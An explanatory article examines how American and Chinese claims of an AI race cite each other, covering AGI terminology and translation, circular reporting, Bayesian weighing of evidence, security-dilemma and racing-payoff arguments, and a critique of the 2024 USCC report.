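# How American and Chinese claims about an AI race cite each other

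## The race claim and the institutions that make it

The "AI race" between the United States and China is the idea that each country is hurrying to develop advanced artificial intelligence before the other does. American fears of losing such a race date from 2017, when the Chinese government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Chinese officials and scholars have since written about the race too, often in reply to Americans. Much of the evidence that people offer for the race consists of statements from the other country, such as when an American commission quotes a Chinese plan or a Chinese scholar quotes the White House. The quoted side often responds, which gives the first side something new to quote. Whether these statements match what the two countries fund and build is disputed.

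### Three claims under one word

People who speak of a race may mean any of three things. The mildest is that the two countries compete in AI for customers, technical standards and military uses, which hardly anyone disputes. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a staff paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), opens with a "contest" that will shape the global balance of power for decades. It then describes a Chinese strategy of spreading cheap, openly published models through factories and offices, and a contest of that sort has no set endpoint.

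The race claim, in its strict sense, is that a rival state is hurrying to be first to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks. The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025) says American technologists and policymakers have made this claim since the release of ChatGPT, and rejects it as "powerful, yet misleading".

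According to the stronger dominance claim, a state seeks superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, because the first to hold it could permanently dominate all rivals. Such a lead is called a "decisive strategic advantage". According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, this idea became popular in US policy circles after ChatGPT, together with the beliefs that AGI was near and would arrive suddenly. The argument depends on all of these beliefs. If AGI is decades away, a lead today matters little, and if abilities improve gradually, the runner-up has time to copy them. A few months' lead gives a lasting advantage only if the jump is abrupt and the leader can use it to hold everyone else back.

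Americans have presented this as a plan as well as a fear. In a 2024 essay, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, described an "entente" of allied countries that would build AI quickly and restrict their rivals' access to chips. In his account, authoritarian states could then adopt liberal democracy and share the economic benefits, or face a superior military.

Each claim needs its own evidence. Sales, downloads and model rankings are relevant to competition. A race to AGI requires a goal and some urgency, which should show in targets, timetables or concentrated spending. The dominance claim requires evidence of what a government intends to do with the technology. In practice, even careful writers shift from one claim to another. ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, a staged debate from early 2025 in which the sceptic of a Chinese AGI race comes out ahead, begins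 with US Interior Secretary Doug Burgum's warning of an "AI arms race" and OpenAI's statement that China is "determined to overtake us by 2030". It then treats the whole race narrative as depending on whether China is sprinting toward AGI. But Burgum's warning could be true even if China were not pursuing AGI at all, and 2030 is the date China's 2017 plan sets for leadership in AI as a whole.

Officials in the Trump administration have said that the United States and China are competing over AI while dismissing the idea of a race to AGI. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". David Sacks, then the administration's AI czar, took winning to mean that the world runs on American technology.

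The word "China" is as ambiguous as "race". Eddie Wu, the chief executive of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, has said that the company's ultimate goal is AGI. His reason was commercial: wages make up half of world output, so a machine that does people's work would create the world's largest industry. His statement is evidence only about Alibaba. Qian, in *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki*, describes an "AGI Bar" in Shanghai whose owners joke that it is "all about bubbles", and advises anyone who asks how seriously China takes AGI to first decide what they mean by AGI and whom they mean by China.

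### What counts as AGI and superintelligence

Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, defines AGI in a way close to the definition above in Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026), as systems that can do basically anything humans can do, at least in cognitive tasks. He uses "superintelligence" to mean systems that exceed human abilities.

Other speakers define AGI differently. In its 2024 report to Congress, the USCC defined AGI as systems at least as good as people in all cognitive domains, which "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". The second half of that definition describes superintelligence. *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models*, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, uses a less demanding definition, in which general AI replicates or exceeds "most human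 cognitive skills". Under Wu's definition, AGI would have more than 80 percent of human capabilities. David Edelman, a former White House official who appeared with Chan, thought one could argue that a form of AGI already exists. A Chinese company could therefore announce that it is pursuing AGI in Wu's sense, and an American reader using the USCC's definition would think the company was aiming for far more than it was.

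"Superintelligence" acquired a second meaning in September 2026, when President Trump, who dislikes the term "AI", began calling all AI "super intelligence". That month the American and Chinese governments agreed to hold talks on the technology. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) shows that the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and China's State Council a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", in otherwise nearly identical sentences. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House also said that the two leaders had agreed to use the new term. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, still used "artificial intelligence" in *Urgent* (2026). Anyone quoting an American official on "super intelligence" now has to check whether the speaker means machines beyond human ability or simply AI.

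### One Chinese term, two readings

In most translated Chinese statements about AGI, the original term is *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能), in which *tongyong* can mean "general" or "general-purpose". Heide's *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing* lists three English translations, used depending on context: artificial general intelligence, general artificial intelligence and general-purpose artificial intelligence. The first makes a Chinese policy seem to aim at human-level machines, while the last makes it seem to aim at versatile software.

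Luong writes that in Chinese documents the term has the looser sense of broadly capable AI and does not equate such systems with human intelligence. CSET's translators interpret it the same way in their English version of *Song-Chun Zhu* (Yuan 2025), an interview with a prominent Chinese AI scientist. They explain in a note that Chinese writers usually mean a broadly capable form of AI.

Two of CSET's analysts disagree. William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang told Kuo, in *Chinese artificial general intelligence myths and misinformation*, that their team had studied thousands of Chinese AI documents and found the Chinese and English terms used interchangeably, often with "AGI" in parentheses after the Chinese. They add that Ben Goertzel popularised "AGI" in the early 2000s and that his colleague Pei Wang proposed the Chinese term for the same concept. "Both sides are talking the same endgame,"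 they conclude. Oddly, Luong and CSET's translators both refer readers to a 2022 CSET report on this question whose lead author is Hannas.

The term's origin shows what Wang meant by it, but that is weak evidence of what a planning official means by it twenty years later. The meaning is clear in documents that include "AGI" in parentheses, but the most quoted official sentence does not. It dates from April 2023, when the Politburo, the Communist Party's 24-member leadership body, called for attention to the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*. This was the first time an account of a Politburo meeting had promoted it. The state-run *Economic Daily* then defined the term as an AI system with "universality, autonomy, creativity, and learning capability". A couple of months later, according to ChinaTalk, an opinion article in the *People's Daily* contrasted it with specialised AI and placed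 it in its "early stages". Neither description mentions human level, though "autonomy" and "creativity" imply more than versatility.

Zhu Songchun, the scientist in Yuan's interview, plainly means more than "general purpose AI", the translators' phrase. He directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI), and he requires a system that can complete unlimited tasks, notice by itself what needs doing and act on its own values. He tests for this with a method inspired by developmental tests for human infants. Neither reading fits every case, so the choice depends on who is speaking. The looser reading is safer for a government document that doesn't explain the term. Scientists and company founders often mean human-level AI, and founders such as Wu sometimes make this clear by using the English letters "AGI".

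The choice of translation can even affect which document is credited with first mentioning AGI. Trivium China's *What China's 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* counts a phrase from March 2026, "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", as the first explicit reference to AGI in a major national policy document. Yet the same six characters for "general artificial intelligence" appear in the 2017 plan, in a line about mathematical models and theory. Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* quotes that line as proof of an early AGI objective, but later says that policy in 2017 and 2018 stopped short of using the term. A post about the 2026 phrase on an English-language forum was headlined *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, though the poster conceded that the phrase filled less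 than half a sentence in 140 pages.

### Who speaks, and with what authority

| Speaker | What it is | Official weight |
|---|---|---|
| White House | The US president, his advisers and offices | Executive orders bind federal agencies; action plans set priorities; interview remarks bind nobody |
| USCC | Commissioners whom congressional leaders appoint | Advice to Congress in a yearly report; staff papers rank lower |
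| House Select Committee on China | Members of Congress from both parties, since 2023 | Hearings, investigations and reports; it cannot advance bills itself |
| US think tanks and AI companies | Private bodies, some with government funds or contracts | None, whatever their influence |
| State Council | Executive branch of the Chinese government | Plans and "Opinions" that ministries and provinces turn into measures |
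| National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) | China's top economic planning body | Its measures bind within its field; its articles explain policy |
| Chinese foreign ministry | China's voice toward other states | Official positions on foreign affairs; it does not set AI policy |
| Party journals, such as *Qiushi* | Magazines of Communist Party bodies | High for a leader's speech, low for a scholar's essay |
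| Chinese state media | Xinhua, the *People's Daily* and others | High for official texts; otherwise it depends on the author |
| University and ministry institutes | Research bodies, many with state money | Research and advice, generally nonbinding |

The most authoritative American statement of a race is the first line of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which describes the United States as in a race for "global dominance in AI". The line resembles the dominance claim, but it refers to AI, not AGI, and the plan pursues dominance largely through wide adoption of American technology. The USCC went further in 2024 by recommending a government AGI programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, though this was only advice. Luong's more careful terminology is the work of one analyst and is not evidence that the Commission has changed its mind.

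Think tanks have no authority over policy, but some of their staff gain it by joining the government. Transformer, drawing on reporting by *Wired*, says that several officials who had overlapped at CSET and the White House science office did key work on the October 2022 chip export controls.

The most common mistake with Chinese sources is to treat everything in a state newspaper as policy. Three articles in the *People's Daily*, the Party's main newspaper, show how much the author matters. The NDRC compared AI there with the steam engine, electricity and the internet. The 2023 opinion article explained a Politburo sentence, as such articles are known to do, so the opinion page has some value as evidence. In February 2025 Gao Wen, the head of a large state laboratory, wrote in the paper that AI is the "strategic commanding height in great power competition". An American report could attribute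 any of the three to "Beijing", and its conclusions would be quite different depending on which it chose. Gao once briefed Xi Jinping on AI, and his article shows what a senior scientist can publish in the Party's newspaper, but it doesn't commit the government to anything.

Yuan's interview with Zhu reached American readers by a longer route. It followed a speech at a university forum and appeared in *Economic View*, an online outlet of China News Service, a state-run agency aimed partly at the Chinese diaspora and foreigners with connections to China. CSET then translated it. The English title begins "The Race to General Purpose Artificial Intelligence", but the Chinese headline contains no word for "race". It describes general AI as a technological competition (*keji jingzheng*) and, even more, a struggle over who controls the narrative. Zhu also sits on the national committee of a political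 advisory body, so a writer in a hurry could present him as an official.

State news agencies publish official texts. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) is in effect the Chinese government's account of that meeting, and the central government has posted it on its website. A commentary from the same agency would deserve less weight.

Even the highest-ranking Chinese documents, such as five-year plans and State Council Opinions, need careful reading, because a phrase in them may matter a good deal without any budget behind it. *Forum*, from DigiChina, a Stanford University project that translates and analyses Chinese technology policy, describes the current five-year plan as a central orienting document for policy through 2030. The Jamestown Foundation's *'AI +' Initiatives Multiply After Years of Experimentation* says that State Council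 Opinions often function as signals and open a period of further policymaking. Standards and specifications from government think tanks rank lower, and DigiChina's *Lexicon* describes them as generally nonbinding, though useful to companies that want to know where regulation is going.

Minor voices get quoted as policy partly because the major ones say so little. Geopolitechs' *What is AGI* describes official Chinese statements as cautious and seldom concerned with AGI as a concept. Americans, who argue about AGI almost daily, fill this "information vacuum" with guesses, including that China has a hidden Manhattan Project.

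### From 2017 to November 2026

- 20 July 2017: The State Council issues its New Generation AI Development Plan. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) appears within two weeks.
- October 2022: The Biden administration restricts China's access to advanced chips.
- April 2023: The Politburo promotes *tongyong rengong zhineng*.
- November 2024: The USCC recommends its AGI programme.
- January 2025: The Chinese company DeepSeek releases R1, a model close to the best American ones, on the day Trump takes office.
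- July 2025: The White House publishes the AI Action Plan.
- August 2025: The State Council issues its "AI+" policy, the *Opinions of the State Council on Deepening the Implementation* of AI across the economy.
- November 2025: Trump launches the Genesis Mission, a federal programme for AI in science.
- March 2026: China adopts its 15th Five-Year Plan.
- 23–25 September 2026: Xi visits Washington. The two governments agree on an AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents.
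- 19 November 2026: Xi and Trump meet in Shenzhen, where Xi calls for AI to remain under human control. A day later US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says the leaders agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

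## How a rival's words turn into evidence

People who quote a remark from the rival country rarely know what prompted it, and sometimes it was a reply to something their own side had said.

### The loop, stage by stage

An invented but ordinary case shows how this happens.

1. The director of a Chinese AI laboratory tells a university forum that China must not fall behind in general AI. He has just read about an American proposal for a huge AGI programme, and he wants the provincial officials in the room to renew his funding.
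2. An American translator picks this speech out of dozens because it mentions general AI. Her readers don't see the speeches she passed over, and they may not learn who was in the room.
3. A think tank quotes one sentence in a report on Chinese strategy. "A laboratory director said" becomes "China says", and the date moves to a footnote. The American proposal that prompted the speech drops out altogether.
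4. Members of Congress quote the report and vote money for an American programme. The sentence now has an official standing in Washington that it never had in Beijing.
5. A Chinese analyst cites the vote as proof that the United States is racing, and the laboratory director quotes the analyst in his next speech.

No one who quotes the speech lies, but each person has to shorten it, and each cut looks harmless. By the time Congress votes, the quotation no longer includes the speaker's rank, the audience, the date or what prompted the speech, all of which a reader needs to judge what it proves. Omitting the prompt does the most damage, because without it a reader can't see that the speech was a reply and it looks like a plan.

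A translator's choice of what to translate can mislead even when the translation is accurate. Chinese officials, scientists and executives publish so much about AI that anyone who looks for alarming sentences will find some every week, whatever the government intends. A reader who sees only those sentences can't tell how much the translator searched through to find them.

*Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, by He and Heeks, reviews 62 academic publications that use the phrase "AI cold war", along with a selection of policy documents. It traces the phrase to an October 2018 article in *Wired*, which in turn pointed to an essay by Henry Kissinger in *The Atlantic*. Several of the writers reviewed think that each government's security language reinforces the other's. One, Zeng, argues that China's central government presents AI as a matter of national security to mobilise local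 governments, companies, intellectuals and the public, so much of its language is aimed at people at home. Chinese officials reject talk of a new cold war and accuse Washington of a "cold war mentality", but He and Heeks think these objections have probably made the phrase more popular.

Many of the reviewed writers say that Americans exaggerate the Chinese threat, as they once did with the Soviet "missile gap". A smaller group also criticises the narrative but accepts that some of the security concerns are genuine. The review searched for "AI cold war", which finds people who have chosen to argue about that phrase, so it shows that scholars believe in mutual reinforcement but doesn't measure how much of it there is.

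### Two booklets, 1981 and 1982

The United States and the Soviet Union nearly completed such a loop in four months. In September 1981 the Pentagon published *Soviet Military Power*, a glossy 99-page booklet. *Pentagon Plans to Publish Study Describing Soviet Armed Strength* (Gwertzman, 1981) reports that officials said they wanted to dispel doubts, especially in the United States and Western Europe, about their claim that Moscow's spending was leading it to military superiority. According to a memo to the president in the Reagan Library, NATO allies had asked for declassified material documenting the threat, and officials broadcast the launch to Europe by satellite.

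Most of the basic facts were already public, and the booklet left out most of what a reader needed to weigh them. Leslie Gelb, in an analysis printed alongside Gwertzman's report, gave the example of military spending. The Pentagon said the Soviet Union had spent 12 to 14 percent of its national output on the military over 25 years, while the American share averaged about 7 percent. It didn't mention that the American economy had been at least twice as large, which made the totals much closer. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger put the Soviet forces at more than 4.8 million men, but the Christian Science Monitor's *Pentagon's new book of Soviet military might* cited a London institute's estimate of 3,658,000, which excluded some 500,000 internal security, railroad and construction troops. Weinberger denied timing the booklet to influence Congress's decisions on the defence budget, though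 analysts thought it came at a convenient moment.

Moscow answered in January 1982 with *Whence the Threat to Peace*, 78 pages long and just as glossy. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Moscow's booklet on US arms joins superpower propaganda battle*, the Soviet authors accepted nearly all the American figures for Soviet forces but complained that the Pentagon had hidden a "rough military parity" by leaving out Western forces. They quoted Secretary of State Alexander Haig in support. They also repeated a remark by President Reagan. A journalist had asked him whether a tactical nuclear exchange could stay limited, and he had said he could imagine one against troops "in the field" that did not lead either big power to push the button. The Soviet authors added that by "field" he "quite definitely meant the European Continent". They thus presented his answer to West European readers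 as evidence that Americans might fight a nuclear war on their land.

A State Department spokesman then dismissed the Soviet booklet as a "slick repackaging job", and according to *Rejoinder to Pentagon* (1982), a report in the New Zealand newspaper *The Press*, the Soviet news agency Tass angrily rebutted him.

TIME's *Soviet Union* judged many of the Soviet claims false, but both booklets described weapons that existed. The Soviet Union had fielded about 250 launchers for its SS-20 missile, and NATO planned to deploy new American missiles in response. Each side's words strengthened the other's case. The episode also differs from the loop above in its audience, because both governments wrote largely to win over Western Europeans.

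### Counting one source several times

A reader who found the same figure for Soviet forces in both booklets might have thought that Moscow had confirmed it independently, when the Soviet authors had accepted Washington's number. This error, in which several reports seem to confirm one another but rest on one source, is called circular reporting. It is easy to make because counting reports takes less work than tracing their sources.

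Steven Greenberg, a neurologist at Harvard Medical School, measured a similar error in medicine. In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (2009), he examined many specialists' belief that beta amyloid, a protein known for its role in Alzheimer's disease, accumulated in and injured the muscles of patients with inclusion body myositis. He collected all 242 English-language papers in the PubMed database that addressed the belief and mapped the 675 citations in them that concerned it. He sorted the papers by whether they contained relevant experimental data and the citations by whether they supported the belief. A colleague checked 17 percent of the papers.

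Of the ten most important papers with data, four supported the belief and six weakened or contradicted it. The four supportive papers all came from one laboratory, and two of them probably reported mostly the same results. In three of the six contrary papers, researchers at independent laboratories examined a total of 35 patients. They found no affected muscle fibres in 28 patients and no more than five in any of the others, although a typical sample contains thousands of fibres. Later authors gave the supportive papers 94 percent of the citations and the contrary ones 6 percent, without rebutting the contrary results.

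Meanwhile, citations supporting the belief grew sevenfold between 1996 and 2007. Greenberg also counted "citation paths", the chains of references that link one paper to another. Supportive paths grew 777-fold over the same period, to 220,553, while there were 28 critical paths. Of all the paths, 95 percent ran through four review articles by a single research group, none of which contained new data.

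Later authors also stated claims with more certainty than their sources had. One team wrote that the protein deposits "may represent early changes" in the disease, and a later author cited them while stating as fact that the deposits come first. In another case, researchers had found none of the protein in three of five patients, and three later papers cited this as confirmation. Researchers then used the literature to apply for grants. Greenberg obtained nine successful grant proposals and found distortions of these kinds in eight.

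He showed that the belief's authority came from selective citation. When he simulated a literature in which authors also cited the contrary findings, five of the six neglected papers became authorities. He did no experiments of his own, so he didn't show that the belief was false. He had also chosen the case himself, and the bias may be milder elsewhere. *Selective citation in scientific literature* reports that papers that found harm from the chemical bisphenol A were 1.5 times more likely to be cited than papers that did not. But *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* describes a similar analysis of research on a type of lung surgery, which found a "frenzy of mutual citation" among believers and only two citations of an article that questioned whether the surgery worked.

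This can happen at least as easily in foreign policy. Most Americans who write about Chinese AI can't read Chinese, so they depend on a small number of translators and reviewers, much as the myositis researchers depended on four review articles. "China could be seeking AGI" can become "China is seeking AGI" in a single citation. The problem is also worse than in myositis research because the subject can react. A government reads what its rival writes and may answer it or change its plans.

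### When the words are good evidence

Governments have good reason to read each other's plans and speeches, and two countries can quote each other for years without making this mistake. If an American analyst finds a Chinese budget line for an AGI project, and a second analyst independently finds the project's building, the two findings support each other. Problems arise when the findings depend on one another, or on what the analysts' own country has said or done. Two questions help detect this dependence.

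To check whether a source is independent of those already counted, a reader has to trace each citation back to the original speech or document and count the originals. Even separate originals can draw on the same earlier statement. If three Chinese scientists each expand on the same Politburo sentence, readers learn more about that sentence than about three separate plans.

A rival's statement is weak evidence that it has a particular programme if it would have said the same thing without one. Almost any government will say that it wants to lead in an important technology, so such a statement barely distinguishes a country with a crash programme from one without. A budget with a deadline for human-level AI would distinguish them much better.

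Provocation matters because it supplies another reason for a statement. The more completely it explains the words, the less they show about a secret programme. But knowing whether somebody provoked a statement is not enough to judge it as evidence. A provoked reply can be revealing if only a country with a programme would reply that way, and a speech that ministers give every year can be worthless even if nobody provoked it.

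Actions usually deserve more weight than words because they take more resources, and a country that isn't racing is unlikely to commit its scarce chips to a single AGI project just for show. But actions can also be responses to a rival. If China began a crash programme in 2027 because Congress had funded one in 2026, the programme would be real, but it wouldn't show that Congress had been right about China in 2026.

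### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. An analyst starts out thinking there is a 10 percent chance, or odds of 1 to 9, that the rival has a crash programme to build AGI. Three reports then appear, each of which she judges three times as likely to appear if the programme exists as if it doesn't. Under Bayes' rule, she should multiply the first number in the odds by three for each independent piece of evidence.

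| What lies behind the three reports | Odds | Chance of a programme |
|---|---|---|
| Three independent sources | 27 to 9 | 75% |
| One statement, repeated three times | 3 to 9 | 25% |
| One reply that the rival would have made either way | 1 to 9 | 10% |

The same number of reports can therefore make the programme probable or leave her estimate unchanged. Cases in between are common. If the second and third reports repeat the first but their authors also did a little checking, worth a factor of 1.5 each, the odds come to 6.75 to 9, or a probability of about 43 percent.

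Often the analyst won't know whether the reports share a source. The midpoint between 75 and 25 percent is then usually too high an estimate, because three matching reports are themselves a sign of copying. If she thinks independence and copying equally likely beforehand, and each report had a one-in-ten chance of appearing if there was no programme, three matching reports are much more likely to come from one copied statement than from three independent sources. The chance of a programme is then about 26 percent, hardly more than if she knew the reports were copied.

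Her starting point also matters. If she had started at 50 percent, the three answers in the table would have been 96, 75 and 50 percent, so two careful people who start from different estimates can read the same reports and still disagree about China. The same arithmetic applies to a Chinese analyst with three reports about an American programme, and to anyone with three articles saying that China is *not* racing. If all three articles rely on an interview with one expert, they count as one piece of evidence.

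### The security dilemma

The security dilemma explains how honest governments can drive such a loop. One state takes a step for its own safety, another sees a threat in it and responds in kind, and both end up less safe. The political scientist Robert Jervis, who wrote the best-known account of the problem in 1978, argued that it is worst when attacking is easier than defending and when nobody can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. He also noted that leaders who know their own aims are peaceful tend to assume that the rival knows it too. When the rival arms itself in response, they see no innocent explanation and conclude that it was hostile all along. People make the same mistake when they read a rival's statement without knowing what prompted it.

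AI fits the second of Jervis's conditions well. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) note in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles", and that assessments of what it can do are imprecise. Most AI also has both civilian and military uses. It is less clear that AI favours attack. Some analysts fear that AI could disarm a rival by locating its submarines and mobile missiles, but the political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could defeat such attempts. Even so, the difficulty of counting AI is enough to make quotations important. The Pentagon could support its booklet with a count of missile launchers, but someone judging another country's progress toward AGI has fewer such numbers and relies more on what people there have said.

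### Why the case for racing needs a racing rival

The belief that the rival is racing also supports a policy of racing. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) list four assumptions behind the view that a state should race. Three resemble the beliefs behind the dominance claim and concern how soon AGI will come and how much power it would give whoever controls it. The fourth is that some other state is racing or is likely to. Without that assumption, they write, there is "no urgent need" to race.

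The paper illustrates the argument with payoffs for one state, where a higher number means a better result. The middle column shows the payoffs as supporters of racing see them, and the right column shows them after the paper's corrections.

| What happens | Supporters' view | Corrected view |
|---|---|---|
| Neither state races | 3 | 3 |
| Only this state races | 4 | 3 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 |
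| Both race | 2 | 1 |

In the supporters' view, a state does better by racing whatever its rival does, since it gets 4 rather than 3 if the rival holds back and 2 rather than 0 if the rival races. On this view, evidence that the rival is racing would add only urgency. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower two of these payoffs. The payoff when both states race falls because haste raises the risk of catastrophe, whether through loss of control over AI or through a preventive war. The payoff for racing alone falls because a narrow lead may not bring domination, since the rival could, for instance, steal the leading models or sabotage the data centres. With these lower payoffs, a state gains nothing by racing against a rival that isn't racing, so the case for racing depends on what the rival is doing.

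Supporters of racing can still argue from the corrected table. In it, racing is never worse than holding back and is better if the rival races, so they can say that a government with any doubt that its rival will hold back should race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum avoid this conclusion only by adding that a state's decision affects its rival's. A state that races gives its rival a reason to fear domination, and may convince it that mutual restraint is hopeless. The belief that the rival will race could then become a "self-fulfilling prophecy".

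Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh gave an early version of this warning in a 2018 paper, "An AI Race for Strategic Advantage", which treats the language of a race as a risk separate from those of an actual race. Rendall and colleagues apply the idea to China. In their view, China isn't obviously trying to beat the United States to superintelligence but "may feel compelled to do so" if the race narrative takes hold. If China did start racing for that reason, the people who had said too early that it was racing would look far-sighted.

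These warnings deserve the same scrutiny as the race claim. The three aren't independent, because Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also wrote the 2026 paper, with Rendall, and both papers rely on Ó hÉigeartaigh for the view that China isn't racing. The warnings also describe a plausible mechanism without showing that any government has yet started a race to AGI because of its rival's rhetoric.

### Planning for the worst

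A supporter of racing can accept all of this and answer that prudent governments don't wait for proof. The answer is strongest for people who hold what Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, call the "dominance doctrine". On this view, once AI can do AI research, the leader's progress speeds up and the gap widens until nobody can close it, so a government that misjudged its rival would never get a second chance. Even a 10 percent chance of a Chinese crash programme could then be intolerable. Amadori and colleagues observe that adherents believe staying ahead has to be attempted, though they don't confidently predict victory for the democracies.

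The corrected payoffs can illustrate how the disagreement depends on whether racing provokes the rival. This requires treating them as real quantities, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum advise against because they intend only the order of the numbers to matter. If the rival has a 10 percent chance of racing whatever this state does, racing is worth 2.8 on average and holding back 2.7, so the worst-case planner is narrowly right. But if racing raises the rival's chance of racing from 10 percent to above 15 percent, holding back becomes the better choice.

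A worst-case planner would object that 0 is far too mild a score for permanent subjection. If being the only one not to race scores minus 10, holding back is better only if racing would push the rival's chance of racing above 65 percent. But the same objection applies to the score for a race between both states. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning that officials afraid of falling behind might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI. If a race between both states also scores minus 10, because it could end in human extinction, then any increase in the rival's chance of racing makes holding back the better choice. Planning for the worst therefore doesn't settle the question by itself, because there are two disasters to plan for and avoiding one may make the other more likely.

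A government can guard its laboratories and pay for better intelligence on China without saying that China is racing. It can admit that it doesn't know what China is doing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a state should do if it is certain that its rival will race no matter what, but they think no government has that certainty.

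## How American reports and hearings use Chinese statements

The first recommendation in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's annual report of November 2024 is that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. The proposal appears in the chapter *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies*. The executive branch would sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. The defence secretary would give the project a "DX" rating, the highest priority in American defence procurement, which obliges suppliers to fill its orders before others.

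The stated goal is "U.S. AGI leadership", which the United States could want whatever its rivals were doing, and the wording includes no claim that China is seeking AGI. But the Commission exists to advise Congress about China, and most readers will assume that a chapter on competition with China contains evidence that China is racing to build AGI. The chapter has more than 600 endnotes, so readers can check.

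### What the Commission cited

The Commission doesn't attach notes to any of its recommendations, so the lack of one for the AGI recommendation means little. The evidence should come later in the chapter, as it does for other recommendations. For example, the Commission suggests in the same list restricting or banning imports of advanced Chinese humanoid robots. The chapter has about two pages on Chinese robots, including the industry ministry's targets for 2025 and 2027 and a robot dog that carried a rifle in a military exercise. The 27-page section on AI, however, never mentions AGI.

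The section relies mainly on two documents for China's official aims in AI. The State Council's 2017 plan, which the Commission fairly summarises as a call to lead in AI theory, technology and applications by 2030, sets a goal for AI as a whole. Premier Li Qiang's work report of March 2024 announced an "AI+" initiative to integrate digital technology into the rest of the economy. That initiative concerns diffusion, the spread of AI into ordinary use.

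The Commission could have made a better case from Chinese texts. The 2017 plan contains a line about *tongyong rengong zhineng*, and in April 2023 the Politburo called for attention to its development. The Commission's pages on Chinese AI models mention neither. They cite no sources in Chinese, although the pages on military AI cite many. The notes also rely heavily on a few intermediaries. Ten cite the same 2024 report on China's generative AI industry by the analysts Paul Triolo and Kendra Schaefer, including six in a row on computing power.

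The strongest evidence in the section concerns money and hardware. By one estimate, state-led investment in Chinese semiconductors has exceeded $150 billion since 2014, and in 2024 a state-backed fund raised another $47.5 billion. Government departments planned to raise China's total computing power by half between 2023 and 2025, and Beijing's city government aimed to stop depending on foreign hardware for its AI computing centres by 2027. An AGI programme would need chips and data centres on this scale, but so would cloud services, chatbots and automated factories. The Commission itself gives self-reliance as a main purpose and says that American export controls helped to spur the spending on chips. The investment is evidence that China takes AI seriously, but it doesn't establish which kind of AI the money is for.

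The statements from Chinese companies suggest that they are not in a sprint. Joe Tsai, the chairman of Alibaba, said in April 2024 that Chinese firms were at least two years behind American ones. Robin Li, the chief executive of the search company Baidu, complained that China had "too many" large language models and was wasting computing power on them. The Commission quotes both men under a heading about China seeking advanced models "to Outcompete the United States", but its sources show only that companies are trying to catch up with American products.

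Analysts at CSET examined almost 2,000 contracts that the Chinese military awarded between April and November 2020 and found that 119 directly concerned AI. Of these, 38 percent were for autonomous vehicles and 17 percent were for intelligence and surveillance systems. The contracts are good evidence of military competition, but they are for particular tasks.

The Commission took one small project as a sign that the Party wants to "experiment with centralized control over AI as a strategic asset". An institute under China's internet regulator was testing a language model that was based on Xi Jinping's political philosophy and took its answers from a fixed collection of official texts. Another equally good explanation is that propaganda officials wanted a chatbot they could trust.

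The chapter makes a solid case for the mildest of the three race claims, that the two countries compete in AI. It reports that China was having "mixed success" and that the United States led in advanced chips, computing power and models. It names no Chinese budget, deadline or organisation for AGI.

### Helberg's sentence and Lovely's audit

The claim that China was racing to AGI also reached the public through Reuters. On the day the report came out, the commissioner Jacob Helberg told the news agency, "China is racing towards AGI", and said it was critical to take the Chinese extremely seriously. Martina and Tong (2024), who reported the story, identified him as a member of the Commission and an adviser to the chief executive of the software company Palantir. The Indian news site ThePrint published the same text, so the two articles are a single source for the quotation.

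That day the journalist Garrison Lovely looked for Helberg's evidence. His article in Obsolete, *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, reported that the 793-page document mentioned AGI only a handful of times, always in passages recommending that the United States race to build it. None of these passages offered evidence that China was doing so. Helberg did not reply to Lovely's request for comment. Lovely's count of 344 endnotes is far too low, since the chapter on emerging technologies alone has more than 600, but his main finding is correct for the pages where the evidence should be.

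Lovely asked why, if anyone had solid evidence that China was rushing to build AGI, the report had not included it. He did not claim to have shown the opposite. Some of his other arguments are weaker. The 2017 plan's target for 2030 is an AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan, or about $190 billion in current dollars by his estimate. A commercial forecast already put the Chinese market in 2030 at $155 billion, so the target looked to him like ordinary industrial growth. But officials set it five years before ChatGPT, so it is weak evidence of what they wanted in 2024. He also found technical mistakes in the report, such as a reference to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed, and a description of the company OpenAI as "a closed model". These mistakes are embarrassing in a document that proposes a national AI programme, but they have no bearing on Chinese intentions.

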